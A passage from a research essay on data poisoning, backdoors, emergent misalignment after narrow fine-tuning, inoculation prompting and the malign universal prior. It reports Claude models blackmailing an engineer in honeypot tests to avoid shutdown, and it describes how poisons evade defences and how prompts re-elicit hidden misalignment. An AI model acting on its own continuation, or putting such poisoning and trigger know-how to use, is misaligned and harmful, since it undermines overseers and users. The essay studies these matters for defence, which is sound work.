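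Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that networks can learn useful features from poisoned images even when their answers are poor. They kept the part of a trained network that extracts features and retrained only its final layer, using 5,000 clean images. Accuracy was 35.97 per cent for a network with random weights and as much as 69.99 per cent for networks trained on poisoned images. Six of the 11 poisoned datasets produced features that scored at least ten points higher than random ones. The best features often appeared early in training, before the planted pattern displaced them.

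This matters for people who poison their own pictures to protect them, because a company may still extract information from those pictures. It is less useful as a defence for the learner. The researchers took the figures from the best moment in training, which they identified by test accuracy. The clean images are also valuable on their own, since Yu and colleagues' network did better than this, at 82.6 per cent, after training on 5,000 clean images alone. In the attack with the best result, the added patterns were features that networks use to recognise objects, so that result doesn't show how much the network learned from the pictures beneath.

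### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* tests an adversary who knows the defence. Greyscale had restored accuracy to 93.01 per cent against one attack, but accuracy fell to 16.60 per cent when the researchers redesigned the attack to survive greyscale. An attack can survive greyscale by using a pattern of light and dark instead of colours. JPEG compression largely held up against attacks redesigned to survive it, but the researchers expected better adaptive attacks to defeat it.

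Adversarial training is harder to defeat. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that makes the features of different classes overlap, so the images become less useful however the network trains. The attacker and the learner had the same limit on how far they could change an image. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 percentage points, about as much as discarding 83 per cent of the training data would. Simpler attacks cause a far larger loss under ordinary training, about 80 points.

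More recent attacks do somewhat better. Zhu and colleagues note that two earlier attacks aimed at adversarial training work only when the learner trains against changes less than half as large as the attacker's. In one of their tests with adversarial training, their own attack held accuracy to 45.55 per cent. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 74.5 per cent after adversarial training, 21.5 points below training on the original images. That baseline seems to be ordinary training. If so, part of the gap comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy, rather than from the poison.

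Other defenders start with a network pretrained on a large, separate collection of images. Both *When Priors Backfire* (2026) and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that existing attacks are much weaker against such networks. The second paper also found that the attacks were weaker still when the defender froze some of the pretrained layers so that the poison couldn't alter them.

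Marty and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. Pretraining has already supplied part of the true rule, so the network needs fewer additional bits to learn it. In the invented example, if pretraining cut the true rule from 500 bits to 100, the learner would switch from the shortcut to the true rule after 500 examples instead of 4,500. If the shortcut fitted every example perfectly, the true rule would have to become shorter than the shortcut for the learner to prefer it. Pretraining shifts the learner's preference towards particular rules, using data the attacker may not control. This is more like giving the learner more evidence than changing how much weight it puts on simplicity in general.

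Attackers have responded to this too. *When Priors Backfire* develops an attack called BAIT, which Zhang and colleagues list in their survey as aimed at pretrained classifiers. The survey also lists attacks designed to survive greyscale, JPEG compression and adversarial training. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression, other ways of cleaning images, adversarial training and retraining the final layer can all weaken the protection. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, cleaning the images first takes little computing but often fails against complex patterns, while changing the training process is more robust but takes a great deal of computing and may reduce accuracy on clean data.

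The outcome also depends on who moves last. People who publish altered pictures can't change the copies that others have already downloaded, so a learner can wait for a better defence. *LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, describes a method that detects and removes the alterations artists use to keep image generators from learning from their work. But if a developer announces a new defence and then collects fresh data from the web, an attacker who poisons web pages can design new ones to get around it.

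### When a shortcut works too well

An adversary can also make a shortcut work so often that the learner moves on to something else. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even, and the researchers controlled how often this gave the right answer in training. They counted a run as successful if, at some point, the network correctly classified all 2,048 test lists on which the shortcut was wrong.

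| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

An attention head is a component that selects which parts of the input to combine. The larger network learned the true rule most often when the shortcut was most reliable. The smaller network became trapped under that same condition.

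Chou and Hoang explain this by how strongly each group of examples pushes on the network's weights. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it classifies nine tenths of the examples correctly and confidently, so they hardly change its weights any more. The remaining tenth still produce large errors. By the end of training, these exceptions pushed about 17 times as strongly as the other examples in the larger network, and about nine times as strongly in the smaller one. The larger network had room to learn the true rule in response, but they suggest that the smaller one had to use the same weights for both rules. These measurements fit the explanation, but the researchers didn't intervene on the process to confirm it.

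Part of the effect may come from the choice of task. When the shortcut is right half the time, it carries no information, so the network has to learn whether a sum is odd or even without any partial clue. Gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning such parity functions. A feature related to the answer may help the network start learning parity, but this benefit would not extend to most other tasks. Networks did learn an easier version of the task, with smaller numbers, even when the shortcut was uninformative.

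The effect also depends on exceptions to the shortcut, about 1,600 in a training set of 16,384 lists. If an adversary removed them all, nothing would push the network away from the shortcut. An adversary who could remove only some might do better to keep the shortcut at 70 per cent than at 90. The benefit of a second layer also disappeared on one of the four main tasks, where a network with one layer did best.

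Strengthening one kind of preference for simplicity, a penalty on large weights, made the true rule less stable in this case. At the higher of two penalty settings, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached a perfect score with the 90 per cent shortcut, so the penalty didn't stop them from finding the true rule. But 15 of those 21 later fell back to performing almost as if they had learned only the shortcut.

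### Whether robustness requires complexity

Some theoretical results seem to support weakening the preference for simplicity, whatever the adversary. Preetum Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) concerns an attacker who makes small changes to the inputs after training. Nakkiran constructed artificial tasks in which a simple rule is accurate on ordinary inputs, and even on inputs with random noise, but every simple rule fails when the attacker chooses the changes. More complex rules can resist the attacker, though in some of the tasks they have to be exponentially more complex.

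Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke reached a more general result in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure robustness by how fast a function's output can change as its input moves, its Lipschitz constant *L*. A small *L* means that a small change to the input can't alter the answer much. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, and each example consists of d numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

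L ≥ √(nd / p).

The formula comes from comparing the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that any one of them fits noise. In many dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for most inputs, so the chance that it matches n noisy labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to match the labels.

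A model can often fit n labels with about n parameters, but to fit them smoothly it needs about nd, where d is the number of values in each input. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values, that means about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000. The real requirement for a smooth fit is probably lower, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

These results don't carry over directly to poisoned training data. In an availability attack, the test images are clean, so the learner needs an accurate rule but not necessarily one that resists altered inputs. In Nakkiran's examples, a simple rule is accurate. The theorems also describe which functions can be robust, not which one a learner will choose when its data are misleading. A network with 154 million parameters can still learn the planted pattern, and extra parameters may give it the capacity to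 learn a backdoor.

Tao and colleagues' guarantee for adversarial training is useful only if the learner can find a rule with a low worst-case error on the poisoned images, and the theorems suggest that such a rule may have to be complex. A defender who relies on adversarial training may therefore need a larger network. That could have a drawback, since Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks stronger.

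### How to test a change of preference fairly

Most experiments so far change several things at once. Adversarial training changes which patterns a network prefers, but it also changes the training images, the training time and the accuracy on clean data. Marty and colleagues, and separately Chou and Hoang, varied the data and tasks more carefully, but their experiments didn't include an adversary.

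A fairer test would change only the learner's bias and tell the attacker about the change. Researchers could use the activation functions that Teney and colleagues found, which make a network favour more or less complex functions without changing its size. The attacker would know each version's activation function and training method and would design new poison for it. The training data and the limits on the poison and the attacker's computing time would stay the same. The researchers would also have to measure each version's accuracy without an attack, since an attack can't reduce accuracy much if it is already low.

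Suppose the standard network scores 15 per cent under attack, and a network with a different bias scores 80 per cent on the same poison. If poison designed for the second network also brought it down to 15 per cent, the change would protect only against attackers who didn't know about it. If the score fell only to 60 per cent and accuracy on clean data was unchanged, the new bias would be an improvement even against attackers who knew about it. The greyscale experiment came close to the first outcome, although it changed the images and not the network's bias.

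Researchers could apply the same test to methods that don't rely on a single fixed bias. An attacker could plant several unrelated shortcuts if they knew the defender was training a diverse group of models, or choose a backdoor trigger that the network learns more slowly if they knew the defender was removing whatever it learns fastest. Researchers would need to try both shortcuts and backdoors on every version, because a bias that protects against one may help the other. A failed attack would be only weak evidence of safety, since a better attacker might succeed. It would be stronger evidence if the same attacker, with the same effort, had defeated the other versions.

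## Which explanation of its training data does a language model find simplest?

Planting a shortcut or a backdoor usually requires adding something foreign to the data, such as a faint pattern or a trigger, which a defender can look for. An attacker who supplies training text for a language model may only need to choose the examples. Several explanations can fit the same examples, and the one the model adopts most easily may be harmful even if every example is narrow or looks harmless.

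### A narrow task with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice when people asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, using "misaligned" for answers that are harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

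*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that unrequested flaws imply bad intentions, while a request for teaching material gives the flaws an innocent explanation.

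Harmless examples can have the same effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on other subjects, while one fine-tuned on popular tastes did not.

In later work on what they call weird generalization, Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmless personal details that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model inferred the identity, although no single example gave it away. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model said its name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time, but only when the question came with a formatting instruction that had accompanied those details in training. The instruction acted as a trigger for behaviour that was mostly absent from the training data. Betley and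 colleagues also describe inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour.

### Why the broad rule may be shorter

A language model has learned from text by careful, careless and malicious writers, so it can already imitate each kind. If it is then trained on malicious answers to coding tasks, code length suggests that the broad rule "write maliciously" is a simpler explanation than the narrow rule "write maliciously on coding tasks". Suppose that switching to a malicious writer takes 20 bits and that limiting the switch to coding tasks takes another 30 (both numbers are invented). If the training data contain only coding tasks, the two rules predict them equally well, so the broad rule keeps its 30-bit advantage however many examples there are. If the data also include ordinary conversations with good answers, and the broad rule needs 3 more bits than the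 narrow rule to encode each, ten conversations cancel that advantage.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found general misalignment much easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment, judged by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the network's weights, and a stable one still fits after a slight disturbance to the weights. These measures are closer to the weight-size meaning of "simple" than to program length.

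Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run behaved noticeably better on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. The search was limited, so a narrow solution may exist that these schedules don't reach.

If the broad rule is short because the model can already imitate a malicious writer, that ability should be detectable inside the model before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for signs of this ability in a model with 14 billion parameters by having it read the same answers twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then as cautious. Since the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity reflected the change in the speaker's description. These differences pointed in similar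 directions across four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that one can block the broad rule and keep the narrow one. The control with legitimate requests also gave an unexpected result. The first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly when the flaws were unrequested, but by the end of training, models trained on unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the legitimate requests.

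Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They compared the directions associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent. Switching a dataset's format between advice and code, while keeping its content, cut misalignment by about half on average.

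Both results could be right, because Nadaf found his directions by instructing a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, while Li and colleagues took theirs from fine-tuned models. A model might have a general representation of reckless speakers that some datasets activate much more than others. In the invented example, the number of bits needed to specify the broad rule would then vary with the data instead of always being 20.

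Fine-tuning may cause some of the misalignment by weakening the model's earlier safety training, rather than by leading the model to infer a bad author. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but the popular ones caused some too, even though good chemistry answers give no reason to suspect malice.

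### What happens when good examples are added

In the code-length example, a few good conversations make the narrow rule shorter. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. They then asked GPT-4o the same eight questions both normally and with an instruction to put the answer in Python code.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, normal format | Misaligned answers, code format |
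|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | almost none | 0.41% |

Even when nine tenths of the data were insecure code, the good conversations almost eliminated misalignment in the normal format. But the model still learned a much broader rule than "write insecure code". In the code format, it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Mixing in good data had in effect turned broad misalignment into a backdoor, with the code format as an unintended trigger.

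The model can learn a condition from the subject as well as the format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

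Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, at least with these amounts of data. Code length doesn't predict that difference, because it doesn't depend on the order of the examples. It also doesn't explain why misalignment in the code format was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code for some questions.

GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the control with legitimate requests also learned a conditional rule. They gave almost no misaligned answers to normal questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question resembled a request for teaching material. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3 per cent.

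### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues proposed, keeps the training answers unchanged but gives the model another explanation for them. The developer adds to the training examples a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt after training.

In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the trained model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

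A single prompt telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, unpopular tastes, and examples of gaming a task's scoring. The models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In terms of code length, a model that can already imitate an evil assistant can predict much of the data from the prompt. Modeling the writer as malicious in every context would then save few bits.

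Several of their results support this explanation. Only prompts that described the behaviour worked. A prompt with similar wording that left out the errors in the code had no effect. The researchers also taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish. But when they taught it that Alice writes in capitals, "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted trait in a model before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refused to behave badly. It cites earlier evidence that prompts that bring out the trait more strongly protect better.

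Inoculation can work against a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Tan and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model misaligned, then largely prevented the effect by adding a training prompt that described the model as evil only when an unusual token appeared. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the defender had to guess that the attack used a trigger but didn't need to know which one.

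The main limitation of inoculation is that prompts can often still bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against insecure code, then gave them harmless system prompts, such as one calling the model "maximally truth-seeking". These prompts brought back misaligned answers but had no such effect on the original model. With the Hitler data, inoculation usually stopped the model from claiming to be Hitler when there was no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt made it do so almost every time, compared with 31 per cent without inoculation. Some prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also brought the identity back.

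*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a version of the method that uses an invented word. Putting "not" into the prompt often failed to stop the misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state closer to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did, though the evidence is only a correlation.

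Inoculation, like mixing in good data, tends to replace a broad rule with a conditional one. That may be a large improvement if the condition rarely arises. It is less reassuring against an adversary, because anyone who learns or guesses the inoculation prompt has a possible trigger.

Training models on their own answers, written under the inoculation prompt, reduced the problem in some of them. For GPT-4.1, it cut the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from about 22 to 12 per cent and removed misalignment under two similar prompts. Anthropic's use of inoculation in training its own models is probably closer to this version.

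### Why good behaviour can stay narrow

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to behave well in a few kinds of situation often fails to make it behave well elsewhere, which suggests that models don't always prefer broad rules. The study used honeypots, fictional tests in which one of Anthropic's Claude models has a chance to do something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of further training.

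| Further training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good actions and better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on situations like the honeypots improved results on the honeypots but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, even though it had seen far less text and the dilemmas were the users' rather than the AI's. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

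Claude's earlier safety training seems to have taught a narrow rule of the same kind. It consisted mostly of conversations without tool use, and Kutasov and colleagues think this left gaps. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text about how AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Code length may help to explain why Claude learned so little from the good examples. Claude already behaved well in 78 per cent of the honeypots, so each good example carried only about 0.36 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand event. A small adjustment for honeypots may be enough to fit these examples.

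When training examples include the assistant's reasons, the model has to predict those as well as the assistant's actions. A rule such as "don't take the bait" predicts only the action, while a broader rule about what the assistant values can help predict both. This would fit the large improvement from adding ethical reasoning. The quality of the reasoning also mattered in the advice data. As one step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

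In one set of experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The team doesn't fully understand why its methods work, and it didn't measure code lengths.

### A measure fixed before training

The results suggest that a model tends to learn a broad rule when nothing in the data contradicts it and the model can already imitate the kind of writer it describes. A model tends to learn a narrow rule when the data contain good and bad examples that some cue separates, or when it already behaves as most of the examples require. But researchers proposed all these explanations after the experiments, when it is easy to call whichever rule the model learned the simpler one. To test them properly, researchers would need to fix a measure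 of simplicity before training and then check whether it predicts which rule the model learns.

Li and colleagues found a measure that predicts where misalignment will appear after fine-tuning, but not how broad it will be. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more misaligned the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers also showed the pattern. The measure did poorly when they reworded a question or added random tokens to it.

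Any measure would also have to account for large differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. They divided each change in the rate of bad behaviour by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 10 to 55 per cent scores 45 / 90, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

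The extreme results are hard to interpret. The most affected model also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The least affected model had an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged. The results also depended on the test questions. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but it increased discrimination.

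Language models of the same design can generalize differently after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared models whose original training differed only in its random starting point. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, the models answered questions that required combining two facts. Among models with 410 million parameters, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. A general ranking of rules by simplicity couldn't predict such differences, so a measure of simplicity has to apply to a particular trained model.

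*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) shows that this kind of prediction is possible for facts. Mehri and Schütze assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe. Before any training on these animals, they measured how well a linear classifier could read a place's continent from a model's internal activity. They then taught the model the animals for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it could name the right animal for other places. They did the same for 70 relations in 11 models, with the main settings fixed in advance. Within each model, the correlation between the classifier's performance and the model's later success was between 0.87 and 0.92. It is unknown whether a similar measure would work for values or behaviour.

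Researchers could test the code-length explanation by using the model itself to measure code length. For each dataset, they would write a broad description of the assistant, such as "malicious", and a narrow one, such as "writes flawed code but is otherwise helpful". Before fine-tuning, they would add up the bits the model needs to encode each description and the training answers that follow it. They would predict that the fine-tuned model will fit the description with the lower total. They would then fine-tune the model without either description and check the prediction against its behavior inside and outside the training subject.

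The datasets should include insecure code, mixtures with good conversations, and both the honeypots and the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used, because a measure that always predicted broad changes would look successful if tested only on insecure code. The researchers should also fix the style of the descriptions in advance, since a few extra words could reverse a close result. If code length failed and a measure based on internal activity succeeded, that would suggest that training favors rules that are easy to learn, whatever their length. A developer could run the same calculation on a suspicious dataset before using it, but only for harmful explanations that someone had thought of.

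## Can the adversary be inside the prior?

In all the attacks described so far, an adversary invents, alters, selects or withholds some of the learner's data. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a learner could face an adversary even if nobody touched its data. His argument concerns the universal prior, which is used in Solomonoff prediction and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these short programs may describe whole universes with intelligent inhabitants who may want to change what the learner predicts. Christiano therefore suggested that the prior is "malign".

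### How a short program could contain an adversary

Mark Xu (2020) set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose a learner has to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and reads off what the person types. The third takes far longer to run, but it may be the shortest, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. The universal prior ignores running time, so only length matters. A fourth program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads off their results.

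The shortest way to do something can be roundabout, so the fourth program could be short even though it sounds needlessly complicated. Xu imagines a programming language in which every character has to be typed ten times, except in quoted text. If the language has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, the shortest version of almost any program is an ordinary program inside quotation marks, with any security flaws that ordinary code has.

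Simple laws may be enough to produce intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Xu guesses that the rules take 6 bytes to describe, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8, and an instruction about which cell to read and when takes 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte estimate is the most doubtful, since Xu has no example of a starting pattern that small producing intelligence.

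The inhabitants of such a universe could discover that its laws are simple and conclude that a program describing it has some weight in the universal prior. They could then look for output channels, which are places that a short program would be likely to read from. Xu gives the example of a program in the prior that simulates our own universe and, every hour from 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control that program's output by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, but the inhabitants of a simple universe could look for channels with shorter descriptions.

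Next, they would search other universes for someone using the universal prior to make an important decision, and write that person's observations into their output channel. As long as the output matches the observations, their program keeps its weight while programs that make mistakes lose theirs. When the decision comes, they would write something false to influence it in their favor.

Checking where the data came from can't expose this adversary, because every observation is genuine. Removing suspicious examples doesn't help either, because the hostile program predicted all of them correctly. The agents affect the learner's world only because the learner gives weight to a program that describes them, and they needn't exist outside that program.

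### Comparing the lengths

The hostile program matters only if it isn't much longer than a straightforward one. A straightforward program needs bits to describe our universe and then to pick out the learner's sensor from everything else in it. The agents can save some of those bits by considering only places where someone is making an important decision with the universal prior. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given civilization, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence. By ignoring the rest, the agents can concentrate their efforts by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which saves about 30 to 40 bits. Writers call this the anthropic update.

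The table shows the comparison with invented numbers.

| What the program has to specify | Straightforward program | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Where to read the output | 200 bits | 20 bits |
| Which learner the agents imitate | none | 60 bits |
| That the agents try this at all | none | 7 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 387 bits |

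The 60 bits mean that the agents devote one part in 2^60 of their influence to this learner. The 7 bits come from Christiano's retelling of the argument in a discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A 1 per cent chance that a civilization makes the attempt adds only 7 bits.

With these numbers, the hostile program starts with 2^113 times the weight of the straightforward one, and data that both predict correctly can't change the ratio. But nobody knows the real figures, and if it took 80 bits to pick out the sensor instead of 200, the straightforward program would be 7 bits shorter than the hostile one and would start with 128 times its weight.

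One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to lying must be longer than one that never switches. This is true of a backdoor, whose rule must include a clause about the trigger. Xu replies that the hostile program has no such clause because it contains only the laws and starting state of a universe. The agents in that universe form the plan to deceive when they work out what would serve their aims.

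Another objection is that agents with opposite aims would cancel out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe might have most of the influence over any decision. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that usually only one or two would interfere.

It is also unclear whether the agents could control the output. In the discussion with Christiano, a critic pointed out that a program's instructions for writing output can be separate from the laws of the universe it simulates. The agents can't observe the output, so they can't find out which events affect it. In the critic's example, 80 output instructions with three possibilities each give 3^80 combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that greater intelligence can't reduce.

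Christiano replied that the straightforward program has the same problem, because very few output rules read from a particular camera on Earth. The agents could aim at many rules at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or producing the most energetic events in their universe. This seems a fair answer to the claim that the agents would be helpless, but it depends on a judgement about which output rules are short, and neither side calculated the rules' lengths.

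### Whether the agents could predict their target

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this undermines the agents' plan. The agents live inside a program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. The agents could therefore influence only the exact prior, whose users they can't predict.

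The agents would also face a timing problem if the approximation includes their own program, because they would have to simulate themselves to predict its result. The simulation would always run more slowly than their own lives, so by the time it reached the output they wanted to change, that output would already be in their past.

One commenter replied that the agents could reason without a full simulation. An expert advising a government can guess how officials will choose between rival experts without building a copy of the government. The commenter also defended treating the agents' approximation as exact, as theorists often do when errors are small. According to nostalgebraist, however, small errors can change the whole result. For example, the layer of air next to an aircraft wing is very thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. In the agents'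 case, each approximation may contain agents who rely on a cruder one, and so on, and nobody has worked out where that series leads.

Others suggested reflective oracles, a mathematical device that gives consistent probabilities to programs that try to predict one another. But if agents want to do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction may be random, and then the agents can't use that prediction to send a message. A commenter replied that in other cases the oracle could narrow 2^100 possible actions to two, which would convey 99 bits. Participants on both sides wanted a formal model, but none supplied one.

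The agents might also have reason not to manipulate the prior. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist noted that if the agents use similar reasoning to work out which universe they are in, then by manipulating others they would be choosing a policy under which others manipulate them. Xu considers the related possibility that if everyone distrusts the prior and nobody uses it for decisions, there is nothing to gain by influencing it. Both ideas depend on agents in different universes reaching the same conclusion without any contact.

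Charlie Steiner's 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* takes a middle position. Steiner had expected the straightforward programs to be shorter, but rough estimates suggested otherwise. The danger would be greatest for the first person in a universe to make a crucial decision with the exact prior, because that person is easy to pick out. If everyone used it, the agents would need about as many bits to pick out one user as a straightforward program would. But nobody has a device that computes the exact prior, and practical methods ignore programs they can't run, so Steiner regards the problem mostly as a curiosity.

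### Why Wyeth took the argument more seriously

Cole Wyeth (2025) was at first sceptical for a different reason. If the universal prior is the right way to weigh evidence and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, the learner ought to believe that, and there has been no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth concedes that the prior makes a mistake. People know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it, but a Solomonoff predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Its prior allows for data from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it needs extra bits to explain why the data come from a robot or a brain. A hypothesis about agents who care only about decision-makers provides most of that explanation without those extra bits.

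Wyeth calls the learner's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria. If Adversaria ran a trillion simulations of Predictoria, together they would have roughly the same weight as a single simulation, because a program needs about 40 bits to specify which of them to read from.

The hypothesis must also specify when the agents interfere. Wyeth expects them to choose moments that are easy to describe, such as just after an important decision. Such moments become rare, since at most 1,023 of them can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits. If nothing strange happens at these moments, the learner should gradually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But description lengths grow so slowly with time that reaching this conclusion could take many years.

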